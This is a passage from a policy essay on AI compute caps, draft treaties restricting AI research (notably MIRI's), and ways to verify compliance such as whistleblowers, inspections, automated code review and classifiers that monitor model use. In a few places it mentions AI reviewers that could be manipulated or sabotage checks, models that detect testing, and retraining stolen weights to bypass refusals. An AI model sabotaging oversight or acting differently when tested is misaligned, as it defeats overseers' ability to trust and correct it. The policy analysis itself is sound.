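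Better experimental judgement would strengthen the loop. The calculation includes only the extra work that better models do, and Jaffe and Sherburn add the compute that these models save by choosing better experiments. On their benchmark, each one-point gain in capability has recently been equivalent to about 15 per cent more experiment compute. If AI directed all experiments and no research money went to people, progress would sustain itself under most of the assumptions they tried. If a third of the money still went to human researchers, progress would sustain itself only under the more favourable assumptions, and under none of them if experiments took more than about 30 per cent of spending.

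*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models research as a set of tasks. AI must learn to do a growing share of them, and do them with less and less inference compute, because the number of chips is fixed. A self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49 per cent of the paper's simulations. It occurred in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out experiment compute, so it probably overstates the chance of such an acceleration under a cap. But its results give a reason to slow efficiency research early, before the acceleration can sustain itself.

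*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calculates that, if no bottleneck appears, the pace of AI progress could rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. The paper calls the evidence on whether compute would prevent this mixed. A training compute threshold that would last two years at today's rate of efficiency gains would last about ten weeks if gains came ten times as fast.

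### What becomes scarce

Automation makes AI research less dependent on human experts. In TasteVal, an average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert. A government or company that cannot hire experienced researchers can now get some of their judgement from AI, at least for problems with a clear score. Limits that work through people, such as a professional refusal to do certain research, therefore become less effective. They remain more effective where people still choose the problems and decide which ideas to test at large scale.

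The labour that replaces these experts runs on chips. Whitfill and Wu write the supply of research labour as

L = H + A · K_inf / c

H is human labour, A is algorithmic efficiency, K_inf is inference compute, and c is the effective compute that one AI researcher needs. Each efficiency gain lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but chips running researchers cannot run experiments at the same time. In the TasteVal runs, 40 hours on an H100 cost $100 at the rate Jaffe and Sherburn used, so at least $182 of the $282 total was spent on running the AI agents.

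According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) predicts that compute will take up a growing share of research budgets as AI replaces human work, and proposes tracking that share as a sign of automation.

If AI systems do nearly all the research, a tenfold cut in a developer's chips cuts both research labour and experiment compute tenfold. In the formula at the start of this section, progress then slows tenfold whatever the value of ρ, because no separate supply of labour remains to make up for the lost compute. A limit on all AI chips would therefore slow automated research more than it slows human research. A cap that covers only training runs or experiments would let developers use their remaining chips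 to run AI researchers.

Access to a capable model also becomes more valuable. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, had a compute multiplier of 0.07 on the TasteVal tasks, so switching from o1 to Opus 5.5 has about the same effect as having 33 times the chip time. A developer that runs its model only on its own servers can refuse to let customers use it for restricted research, and both Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 already declined one of the eight tasks. But someone with a copy of the weights could retrain the model to comply and run it on an unmonitored cluster.

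## What a treaty would have to forbid

States can respond to rising algorithmic efficiency either by repeatedly lowering the training compute threshold or by restricting the research itself. A falling threshold is easy to define but becomes harder to enforce every year. A research ban would have to define which research is forbidden, and the existing drafts leave much of that definition to officials.

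### A cap that falls every year

Miotti (2023) proposes a falling threshold for training compute in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. States would ban AI systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP and regulate those trained with more than 10^21. They would meet at least once a year to review the ban's threshold in light of algorithmic progress. The draft defines "algorithmic improvement" but does not limit research into it.

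The table assumes that the parties lower the cap just fast enough to hold the best legal model at its original capability. It shows where the cap would stand if the compute needed fell threefold or tenfold a year, and how long 16 H100s would take to reach that cap at half their peak speed on 8-bit numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the draft treaty of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), assumes the same speed.

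| Years after signing | Cap at threefold a year (FLOP) | Time on 16 H100s | Cap at tenfold a year (FLOP) | Time on 16 H100s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years | 10^24 | 2 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 12 weeks | 10^22 | 1 week |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days | 10^20 | 2 hours |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10^21 | 1 day | 10^18 | 1 minute |

To keep the original two-year margin, inspectors would have to look for ever smaller clusters. According to MIRI's *Summary*, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, one home computer would be as dangerous as the original 16 H100s after 3.5 to 4.6 years. If efficiency rose tenfold each year, it would take about two years. These figures assume that research continues at its past pace, although a shrinking cap would probably slow it somewhat.

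Lowering the cap could also outlaw models that people already use, because Miotti's ban covers possession and use as well as development. A hospital would have to give up a model trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP once the cap fell to 10^23, unless the parties exempted older models. Developers of new models would lose less if they had the latest methods, because they could get the same capability from a smaller training run. But in any field where efficiency improves more slowly than the cap falls, the best legal model would get worse each year.

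A yearly review may also come too late, because a single discovery could make the cap obsolete between two meetings. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

### Limits on training in the MIRI agreement

The MIRI agreement of November 2025, which exists in more than one version, combines fixed compute thresholds with limits on research. It is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence (ASI), which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody can test for that before training a model, the agreement treats any unauthorised development beyond its limits as an attempt to build ASI.

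Under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, anyone may train a model with up to 10^22 FLOP, about a week on 16 H100s, without approval or monitoring. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must submit code, data and a compute estimate to an international technical body, which then monitors the run. Training above 10^24 FLOP is illegal. Scher and colleagues set this limit below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, partly to leave room for algorithmic progress. For models that predate the agreement, the limit on further training is 10^23 FLOP, because developers have already released the weights of many large models and nobody can recall them.

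The method of counting operations matters too. Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, although developers often train with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. The MIRI agreement counts the total number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

Training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on a whitelist that the technical body maintains. A new optimiser would be illegal in such runs until the body approved it, even if its inventors had broken no rule. This would reduce the reward for finding an improvement, since nobody could legally use it at a scale where it mattered. It would not stop people who plan to train in secret.

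Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published a closely related draft treaty online to accompany their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has the same three thresholds as the MIRI agreement but is more lenient about approval. Under its Article IV, a developer may go ahead if the international agency does not respond within 30 days, though the agency can extend the deadline, whereas the MIRI agreement requires consent from both American and Chinese inspectors. Both drafts allow exceptions for some safety and medical work. In the book's draft, these exceptions need a two-thirds vote of the governing council and can permit runs above 10^24 FLOP.

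### What counts as restricted research

Restricted research is research that an agreement would ban or allow only under monitoring. Article VIII of *If Anyone Builds It* lists five categories of it. The MIRI agreement covers much of the same research but defines it more narrowly.

| Subject | If Anyone Builds It | MIRI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training methods | Any improvement to frontier methods that raises capability or efficiency | Methods for general-purpose AI that "significantly" raise capability towards superintelligence or "dramatically" reduce the compute needed |
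| Training across many small clusters | Restricted, as are methods suited to consumer hardware | Restricted |
| AI other than machine learning | All research restricted | States may restrict it later if it seems likely to lead to ASI |
| Making AI chips | Advances restricted | Advances restricted |
| Designing AI chips | Faster or more efficient designs restricted | Faster or more efficient designs restricted |
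| Narrow applications | No exemption in this article | Medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation allowed |

Article II of the MIRI agreement gives examples of frontier methods, including architectures, optimisers, ways of dividing work among chips, training algorithms, and the selection and generation of data. Including data closes a large gap, since better data may account for much of the recent progress. The definition leaves out prompting and other techniques that do not change a model's weights. This conflicts with the commentary on Article VIII, which calls for a ban on better inference algorithms, even though many of them do not change the weights either.

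Both drafts divide restricted research into two classes, controlled and banned. States must monitor controlled research and open it to international review, and they must prevent banned research. The book's draft also forbids anyone to fund, host, supervise, teach or publish banned research. A research controls division, made up of representatives from the member states, decides what is controlled and what is banned. Article VIII of the book's draft does not itself assign the five categories to these classes.

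The division proposed in each draft would answer researchers' questions about where the boundaries lie and could also redraw them. Under the MIRI agreement, the United States and China would form the initial Executive Council, and either could veto a change. If they disagreed, the existing categories would stay in force, so the initial wording matters a great deal. In an emergency, the technical body's director could change key thresholds immediately, but only for 30 days without the council's approval.

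### Four test cases

Suppose an engineer writes a new attention kernel, a small program that performs the Transformer's attention calculation on a chip. Like FlashAttention, it gives the same result in less time. The book's draft probably forbids it, because the kernel makes training frontier models more efficient. Whether the MIRI wording forbids it depends partly on whether "computational resources" means operations or chip time. The kernel leaves the number of operations unchanged, so it would not help anyone build a better model under a FLOP cap. But it would help a hidden cluster. Raising 16 H100s from 50 to 75 per cent of their peak speed, for example, would cut the time to reach 10^24 FLOP from two years to 16 months. It is also unclear whether a whitelist entry for attention would cover every program that computes it.

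A university group that publishes a better optimiser is a clearer case under the book's draft treaty. Article VIII covers any gain in efficiency, however small, and does not exempt universities. If the division classified the work as banned, the group could not publish it, teach it or supervise students who worked on it.

It is less clear whether the MIRI wording covers the optimiser, Muon. Measurements of its gain range from less than 1.2 to about 2. If efficiency triples every year, that is two to eight months of normal progress, which is hard to call dramatic. But ten gains of 1.2 would multiply to more than 6 if they did not overlap, and the agreement has no rule for adding up small improvements.

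The group's experiments might need only 10^17 or 10^18 FLOP each, far below any mandatory reporting threshold for training runs. The same run could be legal as a classroom exercise but restricted as research on optimisers. Researchers also cannot know how large a gain a method will bring until they test it. Scher and colleagues expect some people to make restricted discoveries by accident, and propose that each state set up a secure system for reporting them.

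Article VIII of the MIRI agreement allows work on medical diagnosis, so a hospital could develop a filter that removes blurred scans from a diagnostic model's training data. A filter that selects well-reasoned medical text for a language model is harder to classify, because it might improve a general chatbot just as much. The agreement does not specify whether the exemption depends on the developer's purpose or on the method's other possible uses. In the book's draft, the medical exception covers training runs but not research, so the hospital could get permission for a large run and still need clearance for the filter if the filter also improved frontier models.

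The book's draft would cover safety methods that also improve capability, whatever the researcher's motive, because its definition depends on a method's effects. The MIRI wording also depends on effects, but counts only large ones. Training on human feedback, for example, makes a model easier to direct, and in InstructGPT, an early version, it also brought a very large compute-equivalent gain at following instructions. Officials could class such work as controlled, so that it continued under monitoring, but neither draft requires them to. Scher and colleagues suggest keeping the restrictions until researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems, meaning problems in making AI pursue the goals its designers intend. If the ban blocked much of that research, the restrictions would have to stay in place longer.

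Drafters could replace "dramatically" with a numerical limit, such as a compute-equivalent gain of 1.5. Someone would then have to run an experiment to find out whether it was legal. A method whose gain grows with scale could also be under the limit at 10^20 FLOP and over it at 10^23. A ban on whole subjects, such as all work on optimisers, would be easier to apply but would cover much harmless research.

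### Objections to restricting research

Whether a ban is too broad depends partly on its wording. Scher and colleagues concede that their definition of AI may be too broad, since it should not apply to spellcheckers or image recognition. They hope the research rules will affect only the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the skills to contribute to frontier work. The narrower MIRI wording helps with this, but it may allow too much. If most progress comes from modest gains, a ban on dramatic ones will miss it. If most progress comes from a few large, scale-dependent improvements, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, the narrow wording could cover the most important discoveries and still allow other research.

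A ban would also sacrifice benefits. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, point to AI's value in science, health care, government and defence, and argue that the United States should protect its lead. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would forgo useful capabilities and give up that lead, but reply that people could keep using existing models and that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify the loss. Someone who thinks the chance is far smaller has little reason to accept this trade. The book's draft also restricts efficiency gains in the use of AI, not just in its development, so it could slow the fall in the price of running models no more capable than today's.

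Restricting free inquiry raises a legal problem as well as a moral one. McBride and Thierer warn that limits on AI capabilities could also limit speech and knowledge, and that other countries might press the United States to give up some of the First Amendment's protection of speech. This objection applies most strongly to the ban on publishing and teaching. Scher and colleagues themselves call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea". They cite as a precedent the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone creates it.

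The courts have never settled whether that rule is constitutional. In 1979 the American government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing what the magazine called the secret of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments begin with limits on publication and funding. Limits on public funding would probably be easier to defend in an American court, but they would not affect companies or hobbyists who pay for their own experiments.

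Governments could also abuse central chip facilities and the tracking of researchers, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. One version of their Article IX provides for monitoring the whereabouts of people who used to do restricted research, while another covers only their employment. They argue that the present course is more dangerous, because if someone built a controllable superintelligence, one to ten people might hold power over it. That is a reason to prevent superintelligence, but it does not make research controls safe in a country with weak courts. The safeguards they propose include joint international control, narrow legal powers and transparency.

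McBride and Thierer also argue that illiberal states will never be bound by such agreements, so American restraint would only help rivals. They cite China's refusal to sign a non-binding document on military AI. Scher and colleagues agree that no country should stop alone. They estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both the United States and China would gain perhaps two years before others did. The agreement they propose would therefore deny AI chips to states that stay out and, as a last resort, permit sabotage or military strikes against projects to build superintelligence.

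Those measures work better against hardware than against ideas. A small group in a non-member state could discover a better optimiser on a few chips and publish it, and any hidden project could then use it. McBride and Thierer doubt that states could monitor a treaty, partly because the resources needed for advanced AI are falling quickly. Scher and colleagues instead want to restrict research to slow that fall. Detecting forbidden research would be a separate difficulty for inspectors.

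### Ending an agreement

Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026) examined when states should relax such limits. Finke surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties, including the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. The treaties mostly set out how a single state can leave.

Finke then graded seven kinds of condition on four criteria, in his order of importance: how accurately the condition reflects the danger, how much freedom it leaves to states, how easily they can verify it, and whether it has a precedent. Only progress in preparedness, such as better safety research and plans for mass unemployment, scored high on accuracy. That condition has little precedent, and experts may disagree about whether the world has made enough progress. A fixed time limit scored high on verification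 and precedent but low on accuracy, because the date will arrive whether or not AI has become safer.

He recommends a combination. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. The MIRI agreement has no end date and requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must give up or disable its large chip clusters.

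Finke assumes a cap on compute without a research ban, and notes that better data and algorithms would continue to improve AI under it. That makes ending the agreement risky. If efficiency tripled every year, a training run of the same size would amount to 243 times as much effective compute after five years. If it grew tenfold every year, the figure would be 100,000. If the parties kept the cap fixed and then lifted it, developers could apply five years of new methods to much larger runs almost at once. Finke envisages raising the limit in steps, which would reduce the jump. A research ban would reduce it further by leaving fewer new methods to apply. Under either approach, a state that withdrew would keep what its researchers had learned, even if it gave up its chips.

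### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China have begun to talk about advanced AI, but they have announced nothing close to these drafts. When President Xi Jinping visited President Trump in Washington in September 2026, their governments agreed to create a channel for handling AI-related incidents, but the summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

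The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety, and that the United States had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

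The most specific result concerned weapons. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how this would work.

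The White House issued a fact sheet after the September summit. News reports attribute three AI measures to the White House: the incident channel, the dialogue and an agreement to use the term "super intelligence" (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). None of these limits research, and neither do the commitments reported from Shenzhen.

MIRI proposes reaching a treaty in stages. The two countries would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then set up secure channels between officials, and only later negotiate limits on training and research. The incident channel fits the early stages. A research ban on MIRI's terms would require the two governments to judge which methods bring AI significantly closer to superintelligence. BigGo Finance reports that the presidents discussed superintelligence in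 Shenzhen without going into a specific definition.

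## How compliance with research limits could be checked

Once a treaty defines the research it forbids, governments need a way to tell whether anyone is still doing it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that could help. Aaron Scher co-wrote the MIRI agreement and uses it as his example, though he leaves open which research a treaty should ban. He is uncertain how easy the checking would be. The main difficulty is that much of this research needs only a few chips, and inspectors have no reliable way to find small clusters.

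### Who might break the rules

Scher considers three kinds of violator. A state might run a secret, well-secured project in hidden data centres, and inspectors might not know it exists. An established company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek is easy to find and generally obeys the law, but it could make fast progress if it broke the rules. Academics and others with few resources might continue the research out of conviction. Scher expects them to advance slowly, if at all, unless they find a new approach to AI.

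He sorts the 28 measures into four groups. Eight help to discover or deter secret projects. Twelve apply to companies and researchers who have declared themselves to inspectors because their legal work resembles banned research. Five check what declared chips are doing, and three are meant to stop capable models, algorithms and data from spreading. A few, such as teaching researchers the rules, are not checks in the usual sense but would still give other states more confidence.

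### How few chips and people research needs

Scher and colleagues give rough judgements of how easily governments could find clusters of different sizes. The table shows these judgements and the time each cluster would take to perform 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI agreement's limit on training, at 40 per cent of peak speed. The entry for eight chips comes from Scher's 2026 paper.

| Cluster (H100s) | Prospects of finding it | Time to perform 10^24 FLOP |
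| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | Easy | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 3 days |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 4 weeks |
| 100 | Difficult from about this size down | 10 months |
| 8 | No known method would reliably find them all | 10 years |

A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could break the training limit within a month, and governments might not find it. Limits on research would be even harder to enforce, because about half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue could have been developed on eight chips, though testing a method at larger scale makes a project easier to detect.

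Satellites reliably detect only facilities that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Ownership records account for more chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but located the buildings for only 15 per cent. Epoch AI relied on public sources and looked for large sites, so governments with legal powers could do better. But hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner, and even 100,000 would be enough for 12,500 clusters of eight.

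Skilled people are the other scarce input. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 named contributors to six leading models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. Because some companies publish no such lists, they estimated that the top companies have about 5,000 technical staff in total. The number who matter most may be far smaller. David Luan, then head of an Amazon research laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. More broadly, about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI.

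Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people could plausibly advance the frontier. Governments could regularly interview that many people, but not everyone who can train a small model. The lower counts leave out hobbyists, such as some NanoGPT contestants, who find improvements, though mostly small ones.

Criminal penalties would reduce the number of people who attempt banned research. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, partly because investors would withdraw. He calls this figure speculative, and it depends on whether people believe the authorities would enforce the law.

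Reducing research effort could still make a compute threshold last much longer. Suppose efficiency now improves tenfold a year, so that a threshold with a hundredfold margin lasts two years. If the logarithmic rate of progress falls in proportion to effort, cutting effort to a tenth lowers the yearly gain to 1.26-fold, and the threshold lasts 20 years. But if researchers now duplicate much of each other's work, that rate might fall only with the square root of effort. Efficiency would then improve about 2.1-fold a year, and the threshold would last about six years.

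### Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies

Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the best ways to find secret projects. In a whistleblower system, someone who knows of a violation, such as an engineer or a chip supplier, reports it to the treaty's technical body through a secure channel, anonymously if they wish. Officials compare the report with chip records and other intelligence, and a member state can then ask for an inspection.

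The MIRI agreement would forbid retaliation against informants, override confidentiality contracts that prevent whistleblowing, and have states offer asylum to them and their families. Scher also suggests paying informants. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher and colleagues note that a government may see such payments as rewarding its citizens for betraying their country.

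Insiders can explain what an experiment was for, which satellite images and power readings cannot show. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices a project has and how loyal they are, since someone has to come forward. If each participant had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting the project in a given year, a project with 500 people would have a 99 per cent chance of being exposed within the year, and one with ten people would have about a 10 per cent chance. A government would lower both figures by choosing staff for loyalty.

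Intelligence agencies can look for violations without waiting for someone to report one. They start with people and organisations that have the skills or resources for restricted research. Then they look for signs such as chip rentals, unusual hiring and relevant communications. They also interview researchers and people close to them. Agencies can read published work too, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does when it looks for undeclared nuclear activity. This might catch an academic who publishes forbidden results on principle.

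Such searches work better for large projects than for small ones. Scher expects AI research to be harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are its only inputs with much physical presence. Scher and colleagues think a determined agency would notice an effort with many researchers and chips. They are less confident that it would notice a few people using ordinary hardware to work on an alternative to today's methods.

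### Inspections of suspected sites

Intelligence often justifies an inspection but does not establish whether a violation occurred. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state. The inspected state may not refuse, and inspectors may interview the staff. No state has ever requested such an inspection, so the convention offers a legal model but no record of how well these inspections work.

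The MIRI agreement adapts the idea. A state would have to give inspectors access within 24 hours, and until then officials could watch the site and search departing vehicles. Each country would face at most 20 inspections a year. Both the state requesting an inspection and the state being inspected would have to approve the inspectors.

The agreement also requires consensus in the Executive Council before an inspection can go ahead, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. This makes the draft weakest against a secret project run by either of them, the two states best able to carry one out. Each country would keep its own intelligence effort and could respond to a blocked inspection in other ways, but the suspicion would remain unresolved.

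Nuclear safeguards have a longer record. The IAEA monitors declared sites with more than 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors, and its staff have placed more than 23,000 seals on material and equipment. The agency acted on intelligence from member states when it sought a special inspection of North Korea's undeclared plutonium production. Intelligence also helped it investigate Iran's undeclared enrichment.

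This division of labour would suit chips better than research, because inspectors can count and seal chips like nuclear equipment. Nobody can measure how much optimiser research a building contains, and inspectors may find only computers and people who write software. Scher expects them to look for notes and experiment records, because researchers benefit from writing their ideas down, but with 20 visits a year they would need to know where to look.

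### Auditors and automated code review

Declared companies are easier to check because inspectors already know where they are. Since 1978 the American nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at nuclear power plants, and each plant now has two. Scher proposes similar resident auditors for high-risk AI organisations. They would read each organisation's research plans and records, watch how it uses its chips, and question employees when the records do not match the work.

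AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes "Whole-Lab Inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading companies. They could read but not change internal messages, code and records of chip use, and could use AI systems to search them. Most of this needs no new technology, because companies already keep detailed logs.

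Resident auditors could probably spot a large unauthorised training run, but small experiments would be harder to spot. The proposal suggests that inspectors start with the jobs that use the most compute, and an efficiency experiment may be among the smallest jobs in the company. Auditors would also miss work that employees do elsewhere, and they might not recognise an important idea when they saw it. They would have to judge whether a few changed lines of code count as restricted research, whereas a nuclear inspector can compare a reactor with its approved design.

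Automated review could cover more of the code. A company would submit each code change, and perhaps its experiment logs and research documents, to an AI system. The system would compare the material with the treaty's rules and report only its finding, for example that the code contains a new training algorithm. A human inspector would then read only the flagged cases.

Automated review can handle thousands of changes a day and reveals less to foreign inspectors than open access does. But the inspectors must be sure that the company submits all its code. They must also trust the reviewing system, which could make mistakes, be manipulated or even try to sabotage the checks. If the system reviewed 10,000 harmless changes a day and wrongly flagged only 1 per cent, inspectors would have to resolve 100 false alarms daily.

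Independent tests of a company's models could also provide a warning. If a new model is much better than expected even though compute and known methods have not changed, someone may have found an algorithmic improvement. Scher treats such a result as a reason to investigate, not as proof, because researchers cannot predict capability precisely and some models can detect when they are being tested.

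### Monitoring what models are asked to do

Monitoring the use of AI models that can help with research is another way to check compliance. A classifier can examine each request from a user or another program, the tools the model uses and its answer. If the exchange looks like restricted research, the classifier can block it or refer it to a person. AI companies already use such systems to detect attempts to make biological weapons.

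Scher thinks adding AI research to the list of forbidden uses would be fairly easy. Proving to foreign inspectors that the classifier covers every request would be much harder. Users or models may also disguise the purpose of their work. Much permitted programming resembles AI research. For example, an engineer who designs bridges might ask for help speeding up matrix multiplication.

This kind of monitoring also has to cover nearly every chip that can run the model, because running a copy takes only a few. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's weights inside a secure data centre and closely monitoring the site. This works only if nobody has already published or stolen the weights. They also propose training models to refuse to help break international agreements. They thought this was probably feasible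 for 2024's models after a few years of work, but might be extremely difficult for more capable ones.

Checking whether a cluster is training a model is easier than checking what a running model is doing. With 2025 methods, training needed much faster connections between chips than inference did, so slower cables could largely restrict a cluster to inference. This would stop a company from training a large model on the cluster, but not from using an existing model to look for better algorithms.

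### Reviewing large training runs for unfamiliar methods

Even if researchers discover a method in secret, inspectors may catch them when they try to use it. The MIRI agreement would already require developers to submit the code for large runs. Reviewers, probably helped by AI, would compare the code with known methods and ask about anything new. An unexplained new method would suggest that someone had done restricted research. Reviewers would also need evidence that the chips ran the submitted code, which they could get, for instance, by repeating part of the work in a data centre that both sides trusted.

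This check matters because a discovery is most useful on a large cluster. Suppose a secret team finds a method with a compute-equivalent gain of 3. Eight H100s can perform about 10^23 FLOP in a year, which the method would make equivalent to 3 × 10^23 FLOP with older methods. That is still less than a third of a legal run of 10^24 FLOP using older methods. If the team could use its method in the legal run, the run would be equivalent to 3 × 10^24 FLOP, about what DeepSeek-V3 took to train.

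The largest clusters are the easiest to find and monitor. A team with only a small secret cluster therefore has to choose between using its discovery there, where it is worth little, and using it on a large cluster, where reviewers could see it. The difference in value is even greater for improvements that work better at larger scale. Reviewers also don't have to agree on how large a gain must be to count as dramatic. They only need to decide whether a method is new and relevant to frontier AI.

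A state with a large hidden cluster could avoid this choice by discovering a method on one group of unmonitored chips and applying it on another, without submitting any code. The review therefore depends on first finding most medium-sized and large clusters, mainly by tracking chips.

Better training data would be harder to detect than new algorithms, because a new optimiser is a distinct piece of code, while a better dataset may look much like an older one. Researchers have proposed ways to prove which data a developer used to train a model, but these need more work. Even with such proof, inspectors would have to decide which improvements the treaty forbids. Scher suggests simpler limits, such as a cap on the share of training text written by AI systems, but these limits could also prevent harmless uses.

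### When AI systems do the research

Most of these checks rely on research needing human experts, who may talk, leave records or refuse to take part. AI systems that can do much of the work, as in recent tests of experimental judgement, make those experts less necessary. A secret project would then need unmonitored chips and a capable model, but few experts. Scher calls hidden data centres the hardest problem because they could run both the experiments and the AI systems doing the research.

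Violations would be harder to detect if AI models did most of the research. Under the assumptions of the whistleblower calculation, replacing a staff of 500 with ten people and many copies of a model would cut the yearly chance of exposure from 99 to about 10 per cent. Monitoring where experts work would also reveal less. Criminal law works by deterring people, so Scher's estimate of a 90 to 99 per cent fall in research effort might not apply to a state that could replace researchers with software.

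Automating research would help inspectors in one respect, because intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than intensive monitoring of people. A declared company could record everything its AI systems read, write and run while doing research. But this would work only for AI systems running on declared chips.

Scher suggests preventing models that can do AI research from being built or, failing that, from spreading. One possible rule would limit computer code to 5 per cent of a model's training data and require the model to score low on tests of AI research. However, tests cannot yet establish the upper limit of a model's abilities, and the rule would also make models worse at ordinary programming. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that just running existing models would not obviously do much to advance superintelligence, which made monitoring easier.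 The models of late 2026 are considerably better at research, so a treaty would have to control copies that already exist. Company security is unlikely to prevent a determined state from obtaining those copies.

### Privacy, secrets and repression

Whistleblower channels, interviews and conventional intelligence could be in use soon, but most technical ways to check chip use need years of development. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, also calls for more research and testing. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably require shutting down data centres, though better tools would let them reopen.

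Scher and Thiergart suggest that states could often make up for missing technology with more physical access, but that access has drawbacks. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) explains that instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and that inspections also gave opportunities for spying. Both numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept, not a technical calculation, and the treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

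A research treaty could make a similar exception for experiments too small to detect. That would spare hobbyists and most universities from monitoring but also exempt many of the experiments that produce efficiency gains. Daley adds that better analysis would not remove the conflict, because a tool that extracts more evidence of cheating from a company's records can also extract more of its secrets.

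Inspections could spread some of the algorithmic secrets that the treaty is trying to contain. An inspector who reads a company's training code may learn how to train a model with less compute, and could take that knowledge home. AI Frontiers accepts that its plan would make companies transparent to a rival state, but argues that spies and departing employees already give away much of the same information. If so, inspections would add little to the loss. But if companies improved their security, inspectors could become an important way for efficient methods to spread.

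Cryptography may reduce how much private information a company has to reveal during checks. An article in Lawfare describes techniques that let one side run an agreed program on private data and prove the result without showing the data. A company could use them to show that its code passed a test, but not that it had no other code or chips, so states would still need people to look for undeclared work.

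The burden on individuals may be harder to reduce. Scher's list includes monitoring software on researchers' work devices, phone-free rooms, sting operations and lie detectors, although scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. He warns that governments could misuse such measures to repress opponents or suppress legitimate research. For example, a government could question one of its academic critics under the treaty without suspecting any forbidden work. Some protections also interfere with the checks. Under the MIRI agreement, a researcher's home state may observe interviews to prevent abuse, but its presence would discourage honesty if that state were running a secret project.

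Baker and colleagues recommend that technical monitoring cover only computing that uses thousands of chips for several months, and that several parties approve any enforcement through the chips. The first limit would protect most private computing, but it would also exempt nearly all the small experiments that produce new algorithms. To check those experiments, states would have to rely more on informants, interviews and surveillance of people, the methods with the greatest danger of abuse.

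## What earlier attempts to restrain research show

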